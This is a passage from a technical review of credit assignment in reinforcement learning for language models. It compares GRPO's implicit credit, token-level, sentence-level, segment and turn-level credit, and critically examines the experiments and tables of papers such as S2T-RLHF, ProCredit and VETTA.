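*Shared openings.* *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a special case in which responses to a prompt share an exact prefix. GRPO's update to the shared tokens depends on the average reward of the responses that continue from them, as if GRPO had scored that step by sampling. The paper reports that such overlaps are very common in practice. Coupling between copies of a token extends the effect to responses that use the same words in different places. The effect is less reliable there, because "48" may be right in one calculation and wrong in another.

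### Tests of the cancellation hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues tested the coupling by leaving selected tokens out of an update and measuring the effect on a candidate token elsewhere in the batch. Random tokens raised the candidate's probability in 50% of cases, as expected by chance. Copies of the candidate that the model had predicted with low confidence raised it in 75%. Tokens that met only one of these two conditions raised it in 66% or 43% of cases, depending on the condition. The coupling is real, but the last-layer formula is only a rough guide to it, since updating that layer alone moved a token in the same direction as a full update about 70% of the time.

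In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the tokens that GRPO makes more probable are better choices. For a sample of tokens, they drew 256 continuations from just before the token and 256 from just after it, then converted the difference into credit relative to the policy's other options. Tokens that GRPO had made more probable had higher credit on average than those it had made less probable, within both correct and incorrect responses. This is the strongest evidence against the first premise, because there would be no such difference within a response if the reward affected all its tokens alike.

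However, the difference seems small. The paper plots it in thousandths when varying the number of samples. Many tokens have no effect on the result, which would make any such average small. The estimates are also very noisy for high-probability tokens, because the conversion divides by $1 - p$. At a success rate near one half and a token probability of 0.99, the standard error is about 4.4, although credit can't exceed 1, so only averages over many tokens are meaningful.

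*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) offers separate support. It measures how much the gradients from a group of responses cancel, from 0 (they all agree) to 1 (they sum to zero). This cancellation rate is close to 1 for tokens such as "=" and "Answer:", while gradients for content tokens mostly agree. A high rate doesn't by itself prove that the gradients from good and bad responses oppose each other, since eight unrelated gradients would give an average rate of 0.875.

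If cancellation matters, disrupting it should reduce performance. Training programs often collect a large batch of responses and split it at random into smaller ones, with an update after each. If the two right answers to the egg problem land in one small batch and the two wrong ones in the next, training pushes "Let" up twice and then down twice. These pushes don't cancel exactly, because the model has changed between the two updates. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately separated right from wrong responses in this way, performance dropped substantially.

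They then tried two fixes. The first keeps all responses to a prompt in the same small batch. The second delays the update until the batch has enough correct and enough incorrect responses, which means discarding some responses. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary batches | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 45.0% |
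| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

The largest gain comes partly from stability, because ordinary training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed. Both repairs also make updates less noisy, which could help even if cancellation assigned no useful credit. The results therefore show that the make-up of a batch matters, but they are weaker evidence about why.

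*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples only one response per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, so updates cannot cancel between responses to the same prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on either 128 prompts with one response each or 32 prompts with four each, using the same loss and data. Accuracy differed by at most 0.5 points, so cancellation within a prompt is not essential, at least in that setting. Updates to common words such as "so" can still cancel across prompts, but "48" has nothing to be compared with unless another prompt involves a similar calculation. Using four times as many prompts may have made up for the lost comparisons.

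### Credit carried by the backward pass

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, give a rival account in which credit passes back through the model's internal calculations. To compute an update, the training program works backward from the loss through every calculation that produced the response. The calculations at "Victoria" used attention to draw on the model's internal results for "Canberra", so a penalty on "Victoria" also changes how the model processes "Canberra" in such a context, even if "Canberra" was a good choice.

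Let $h_t$ be the hidden state at token $t$, and let $J_t$ describe how the next hidden state responds to it. The signal that reaches $h_t$ is

$$\hat{\lambda}_t = A_t\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\partial h_t} + J_t^{\top} \hat{\lambda}_{t+1}$$

The first part comes from the token itself and the second from everything after it. The costate in control theory has the same two-part form and measures how a small change in the present state would change the future reward. If a response were a smooth function of the model's states and outside noise, the average costate would equal the gradient of the value, which is the information a critic would supply. Asadulaev and colleagues conclude that training without a critic can still use value information.

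Real responses aren't smooth because the program draws a discrete token at each step, and the backward pass can't go through that draw. The paper argues that attention provides a way around it and that the part missed at each step is at most proportional to $\sqrt{H_t}$, where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy. Errors from later tokens then accumulate. The bound is nearly seven times as high at the choice between "Australian" and "state" (entropy 0.45) as at a token with an entropy of 0.01. The approximation is therefore weakest where the policy has a real choice, which is where credit matters most.

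The paper also defines $J_t$ for the model's final layer, but in a standard transformer, later tokens read only the lower layers of earlier ones, so the argument would have to be restated for those layers. Another problem is that the signal $\hat{\lambda}_t$ contains gradients of the text's probability, all multiplied by the same advantage. These gradients indicate how to change the probability of the rest of the response. The signal has the same form as a costate, but that doesn't make it a gradient of the reward. Supervised fine-tuning sends gradients back through attention in the same way.

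The hypothesis does make a testable prediction, that reinforcement learning helps most when a model has both a usable signal and room to improve. The paper measures the room to improve as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\alpha R}\big] - \mathbb{E}[R]$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and right-or-wrong rewards, this is 0.120 for a model that succeeds half the time, 0.007 at a success rate of 1% and 0.004 at 99%. The researchers ran GRPO on 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved at different stages of pretraining. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60. But the task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D), with the probability of the correct label as the reward. Since the answer is one token, the experiment provides little evidence about how credit is distributed across a long response.

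### When hidden credit fails

When a prompt has few responses, too many irrelevant words match the reward by chance. Suppose the answers to a prompt use 500 irrelevant words, each with a one-half chance of occurring in any given response. With two right and two wrong responses, about 31 of those words are expected to occur in both right responses and neither wrong one, like "Clearly" in the table. With four of each, the expected number is about two. Cheng and colleagues found that the credit gap between rising and falling tokens widened as they increased the number of responses per prompt from one to eight, and also as they put more prompts in a batch.

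A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response succeeds or every response fails, and groups close to these extremes also make credit hard to assign. If one response in eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Every word that occurs only in the right response receives the full +2.65, and there is no second success to compare it with to find out which of those words mattered. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the credit gap shrank and sometimes reversed when successes were very rare or very common.

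Whole-response rewards also fail to correct an error that every response contains. If all the Canberra responses name Victoria, the increases and decreases in the probability of "Victoria" cancel, as they do for a harmless opening word. Forcing the model to use a different word in that position can still reveal the error.

One problem with length is that wrong responses are often longer than right ones. Suppose a right response has 100 tokens and a wrong one 300, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. If the loss averages over all tokens, the total weight is (50 − 150)/400 = −0.25 instead of zero, so words that are equally common in both get a net penalty. In one run with this kind of loss, Hu and colleagues saw responses lengthen until the program cut off 45% of them. Averaging within each response first brings the total back to zero, as it does for sentences of unequal length.

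The other is noise. If one token decides the result and the rest add unrelated gradients of similar size, the noise grows with the square root of the response's length while the signal stays the same. Keeping the same precision at 23,000 tokens as at 500 would then take 46 times as many responses. Longer responses may contain more decisive tokens, which would reduce that number.

In simulated control tasks, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that methods without a critic did much worse than PPO with one, except on short tasks such as balancing a pole. Control tasks differ from writing text in many ways, and the paper describes equal credit as reasonable for language models that get one reward at the end. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write its very long solutions from outcome rewards, so length doesn't prevent models from learning this way, though it may make training take far more compute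 than necessary.

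## Experiments that compare token credit with sentence credit

The fourth premise above is that credit for smaller units trains a better model with the same resources. This could be true even if whole-response rewards already teach some of the right tokens. A fair test changes the size of the credited unit and keeps the model, the data and the source of the score the same. Experiments also differ in whether they take new measurements for the smaller units or only spread the same score differently. If only spreading the score differently doesn't help, that is little evidence about whether accurate token credit would.

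### Sentences, tokens and both under one reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *S2T-RLHF*. They argue that preferences for whole responses are noisy, that dividing them too finely amplifies the noise, and that people judge text at about the scale of a sentence. Their method therefore divides a reward model's score first among sentences and then among tokens.

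To find out how much a sentence matters, the method edits it and scores the response again. The main text speaks of replacing the sentence with alternatives, but an appendix explains that each alternative is the same sentence with one word deleted, normally a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Each sentence gets up to three such edits. For edit $k$ of sentence $i$, let $\Delta R_{i,k}$ be the change in score and $\delta_{i,k}$ the change in the sentence's embedding. A regression then finds the vector

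$$v_i = \arg\min_v \sum_k \big(\Delta R_{i,k} - v \cdot \delta_{i,k}\big)^2 + \mu \|v\|^2$$

where $\mu$ keeps the vector from growing too long. The more strongly the score responds to changes in the sentence, the longer $v_i$ is.

A rule from bargaining theory turns these vectors into shares. With $M_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$, the program looks for positive numbers $\beta_i$ that satisfy

$$\beta_i u_i = 1, \qquad u_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\beta_j$$

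for every sentence, and gives each sentence a share of the score in proportion to $u_i$. Suppose a response has two sentences whose vectors are perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1. Then $\beta$ is 1/3 and 1, $u$ is 3 and 1, and the sentences get three quarters and one quarter of the score. The shares would be the same if one vector pointed the opposite way, so they measure the size of a sentence's influence but not whether it helped.

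Within each sentence, a small network reads the policy's internal state at every token and predicts weights that add up to 1. Multiplying a token's weight by its sentence's share gives $w_t$, and training uses the advantage

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\eta) + \eta\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar{w})\big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w_t$, and $\eta$ limits how far tokens can differ. The clipping keeps any token from getting an extreme weight. Like any positive multiplier, the factor in brackets can't change the advantage's sign, so in a response with a positive advantage, a harmful but influential sentence would get the largest reward.

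Unlike the token weights, the sentence shares use new information, because the reward model scores edited text. The network learns the token weights alongside the policy without testing any token's effect. The edits delete single words, but the method uses the results only to credit sentences.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on human preferences for helpful and harmless responses, using a reward model with 2 billion parameters. They compared the full method with two reduced versions. The sentence-only version spreads each sentence's share evenly over its tokens. The token-only version gives all sentences equal shares and uses the network to divide each share among the sentence's tokens.

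The combined method reached the highest reward by the end of training, followed by token-only, sentence-only and ordinary PPO. The policies' drift from the starting model followed the same order, with the combined method drifting most. Earlier in training, the sentence-only version earned more reward than the token-only version and drifted less.

The next table shows how often judges preferred the combined method's responses. The remaining comparisons were ties. Both judges are small models, and the second is a larger model from the same family as the reward model used in training.

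| Combined method against | GPT-4o-mini: wins / losses | 7-billion-parameter reward model: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 53.0% / 36.5% | 51.1% / 39.5% |
| Sentence-only | 54.5% / 35.4% | 49.5% / 44.6% |
| Token-only | 48.6% / 41.6% | 52.2% / 43.5% |

The combination won every comparison, but some of the leads are narrow. Its seven-point lead over token-only, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, would need about 730 prompts to reach two standard errors. The judges' results also differ on which reduced version came closer to the combination. Neither judge compared sentence-only with token-only directly, but a separate test compared each version with ordinary PPO. If anything, token-only produced slightly better responses in that test, winning 51.4% and losing 38.8%, while sentence-only won 48.5% and lost 39.1%.

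### How much steadier was sentence credit?

The argument for sentence-level credit depends more on stability. Chen and colleagues measured stability early in training (steps 0 to 1,000) and late in training (steps 5,000 to 6,000), and they treat lower numbers as better. The first four rows of the table are in thousandths.

| Measure | Ordinary PPO | Sentence-only | Token-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
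| Change in the training objective per step, early | 11.3 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| The same, late | 11.1 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Drift from the starting model, early | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| The same, late | 5.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Variance of reward scores, early | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The same, late | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Early in training, the objective changed about a fifth as much per step with sentence credit as with token credit, but late in training the changes were almost equal. Ordinary PPO had the lowest variance in reward scores of all the methods.

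These figures are uncertain. The paper reports combining three runs and gives the sentence-only figure as 1.3 ± 22. But an average absolute change can't be negative, so three such numbers with a mean of 1.3 can have a standard deviation of at most 2.3. The spreads must describe something other than variation between runs, so they don't show whether another three runs would give the same order. A later table also lists early drift as 5.7 instead of 3.7 for what should be the same sentence-only version. If 5.7 is right, sentence credit had the largest early drift instead of the smallest.

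The clearest signs of unstable token credit appear at high learning rates. Chen and colleagues tested the first 500 steps of training with the learning rate raised from its usual 3 millionths to 5, 8 and 10 millionths. The token-only version drifted faster than the others and fluctuated more, especially at the higher rates. In a single run at 10 millionths, the attention-based method ABC and the Shapley-based method SCAR fell to negative rewards and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF did not. That run is weak evidence about unit size, because ABC and SCAR also assign credit differently and the run didn't include the token-only version. The paper reports no collapse with any unit at the usual learning rate.

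The paper's theory doesn't settle the question either, because it is about separate sentence rewards, which the training formula doesn't have. According to the theory, such rewards reduce noise by shortening the distance between a token and its reward. The formula instead multiplies one response-level advantage by a set of weights, so any noise in that advantage still reaches every token.

S2T-RLHF took 82% longer per training step than ordinary PPO. Scoring the edited sentences accounted for 8.8 of the 9.5 extra seconds, and the token network for 0.6.

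### Longer and shorter segments

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes new measurements when it divides a solution into smaller segments. Like VinePPO, it samples nine continuations from each boundary and credits the text between two boundaries with the change in success rate. It places the boundaries by counting uncertain tokens, those to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9, and credits only these tokens.

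The researchers trained RhoMath 1.1B on grade-school problems with 2, 5 or 100 uncertain tokens per segment. Segments of two did slightly better than segments of five, while segments of 100, which probably cover a whole solution in most cases, did much worse. They conclude that token credit would add little to segment credit. They didn't test single tokens, but a score shared by two uncertain tokens is close to token credit. The shorter segments also used more continuations in total, so the small gain took extra computation.

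Restricting training to uncertain tokens had a large effect of its own:

| Credit | All tokens trained | Only uncertain tokens trained |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segments of five uncertain tokens | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit adds 9.3 points when training covers all tokens but 3.1 when it covers only the uncertain ones. Restricting training to uncertain tokens requires no new measurement and achieves most of the gain by itself.

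In the paper's experiment on longer solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 73.6% of 500 competition problems after training with segment credit and 62.0% after GRPO, with a limit of 2,000 tokens per solution. The difference shrank to 0.8 points when the limit was 32,000 tokens. According to the listed settings, only the segment run restricted training to uncertain tokens, so this restriction could explain part of the difference at the 2,000-token limit.

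An older experiment, *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024), used larger units of credit without adding reward measurements. It trained Gemma-2B with PPO and treated groups of 3, 5 or 10 tokens, or the whole response, as single choices. The reward model scored every group size higher than ordinary PPO, which treats each token as a choice. By that score, the whole response worked best for summaries and groups of ten worked best for dialogue, although GPT-4 rated summaries from groups of five highest overall. Groups that followed phrase boundaries scored no better than groups of a fixed length, so the gain doesn't seem to come from crediting meaningful units.

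The gain from grouping tokens may come from the way PPO shrinks distant rewards, since grouping leaves fewer choices between a token and its reward. If each choice multiplies the reward by 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away keeps 0.6% of its weight when every token is a separate choice, and 36% when every five tokens form one choice. A token-level run without this shrinkage would show how much the grouping itself contributes.

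### Tokens and whole translations

In translation studies that compare token-level with "sentence-level" rewards, the "sentence" is usually the whole output. Ramos and colleagues (2024) were early to use token-level rewards for translation. They derived the rewards from xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, according to *MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

Feng and colleagues trained reward models rather than translation models. To build a token-level pair, they took the two most probable next tokens, sampled three complete translations after each, and compared the average quality scores of the two sets. Each pair therefore contains new information about one token choice. Their ordinary pairs were two translations of the same text that could have different openings.

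A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO on token-level pairs picked the better next token in 66.0% of test cases, compared with 57.4% after training on ordinary pairs. But the test cases were built in the same way as the token-level training pairs, which favours the model trained on them. That model also picked the better of two whole translations 86.3% of the time when they shared an opening, but only 62.8% of the time when they didn't have to share one, compared with 75.6% for a general reward model with 8 billion parameters. Learning to compare continuations of the same text evidently didn't make the smaller model a good judge of translations in general.

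### Turns and tokens in agents

Recent experiments with agents compare token credit with turn credit. In each turn, the model writes an action, often with some reasoning, and the environment carries out the action and returns a result. A turn may be much longer than a sentence, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about sentence credit.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained three Qwen3.5 models in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, in September 2026. Every task comes with checks that a program can run after each turn. If $\Phi_t$ is the share of checks passed after turn $t$, the turn's reward is $r_t = 0.5(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$. The credit of a turn depends on its return, which adds the rewards from that turn onward to the final result $R$ (1 for success, 0 for failure):

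$$G_t = R + 0.5(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

The method subtracts the average return over all turns of all attempts at the task from each turn's return, then adds a GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. Suppose the agent has to change the time of one alarm and switch off two others, but leaves the last one on. Each of its two useful turns receives a reward of 0.167. The turn that changes the time has a return of 0.333, the next useful turn has a return of 0.167, and the turn that declares the task finished has a return of 0.

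The token version deducts a turn's reward gradually, so that token $k$ of $n$ gets $G_t - r_t k/n$. If the action that changes the time had four tokens, they would get 0.29, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.17 instead of 0.333 each. This does not identify which token mattered, and in a long turn it removes about half of the turn's extra credit over the next one. Ma and colleagues say that the variant "only dilutes the same reward".

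The next table shows the share of 168 test tasks completed, with standard deviations over three training runs for turn and token credit.

| Credited unit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt, final result only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Whole attempt, final result and final progress | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Turn | 71.5% ± 0.5 | 78.2% ± 2.6 | 78.7% ± 0.9 |
| Token | 63.2% ± 3.7 | 74.6% ± 4.8 | 78.5% ± 3.6 |

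Turn credit beat token credit by 8.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 3.6 points at 9 billion, and the two tied at 35 billion. The difference at 9 billion has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is clear only for the smallest model. That result shows that diluting a turn's credit hurts performance, but it does not show that accurate token credit would.

Turn credit adds information that credit for the whole attempt lacks, because it records when each check passed. It beat the version that uses only the final progress by 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points on the three models. For the two larger models, the discount on later rewards mattered more than the unit of credit. Discounting later rewards by 5% per turn lowered the results of turn credit by 3, 10 and 13.5 points, because it gave the early turns of long attempts less credit and taught the models to stop too soon.

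VETTA, from October 2026, combines the two levels instead of choosing between them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic to predict values both at the start of each turn and at each token. For token $j$ of turn $k$, the policy's advantage is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\big)$$

where the bar stands for the average over the turn's tokens. Subtracting this average ensures that the token part only shifts credit within the turn, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

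The token part adds no new measurement. With the settings used, and with rewards only at the ends of turns, the paper shows that the sampled reward cancels and the token part becomes

$$\overline{V_k} - V_{k,j}$$

the critic's average prediction over the turn minus its prediction just before the token. $V_{k,j}$ is an ordinary baseline and has no effect on the average update. $\overline{V_k}$ does have one, because it includes predictions made after the token. For turns of equal length, a token therefore gains on average if it raises the critic's later predictions within the turn, and the last token gains nothing.

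The paper compares several kinds of credit on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It reports success rates on 500 tasks.

| Credit given to the policy | Critic learned both levels | Critic learned one level |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turn | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Turn plus token, average not subtracted | 55.0% | – |
| Turn plus token, average subtracted | 72.8% | – |

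Tokens score 7.6 points higher than turns in the first column but 23.2 points lower in the second, so which works better here depends on what else the critic learned. The combination has the highest success rate, but each figure comes from one training run and one evaluation. With 500 tasks, its 4.8-point lead over the best turn-only result has a standard error of about 2.9 points from sampling alone.

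The best strength for the token part also varies by task. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but lowered it on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 91.9% to 79.8%. The main results use the better value for each task. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA beat the best single-level method on each benchmark by 1.2 points. Those methods used much larger critics than VETTA did, and large critics had done worse than small ones in the paper's own tests.

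### The experiments side by side

The table lists each comparison with the difference, apart from unit size, that most limits what it can show.

| Experiment | Units compared | Source of credit | Task | Model | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2T-RLHF, Chen and colleagues | Sentence, token, both | Reward model's scores after deleting words, for sentences; a learned network with no new measurement, for tokens | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Gemma-2-9B | Sentences steadier early; tokens reached higher reward; both together won | Unclear variation between runs; instability mostly at high learning rates |
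| ProCredit, Ma and colleagues | Turn, token, whole attempt | Checks run after each turn; nothing new for tokens | Tasks in simulated apps | Qwen3.5, 4B to 35B | Turns ahead of tokens by 8.3, 3.6 and 0.2 points | Token version dilutes the turn's reward |
| VETTA, Chen, Yang and colleagues | Turn, token, both | Learned critic | Simulated shopping | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Both together best; order of turn and token varies | Critic's training changes with the unit; single runs |
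| Guo and colleagues | Segments with 2, 5 or 100 uncertain tokens | New continuations at each boundary | Grade-school mathematics | RhoMath 1.1B | 2 slightly better than 5; 100 much worse | Shorter segments use more continuations |
| MA-RLHF, Chai and colleagues | Token, groups of 3 to 10 tokens, whole response | One reward model and a critic | Summaries and dialogue | Gemma-2B | All larger units scored above single tokens | Grouping changes how far rewards reach |
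| Feng and colleagues | Token pairs, whole-translation pairs | Quality scores of sampled translations | Judging translations | Qwen2.5-3B | Token pairs better by 8.6 points at choosing the next token | Test cases built like the token pairs |
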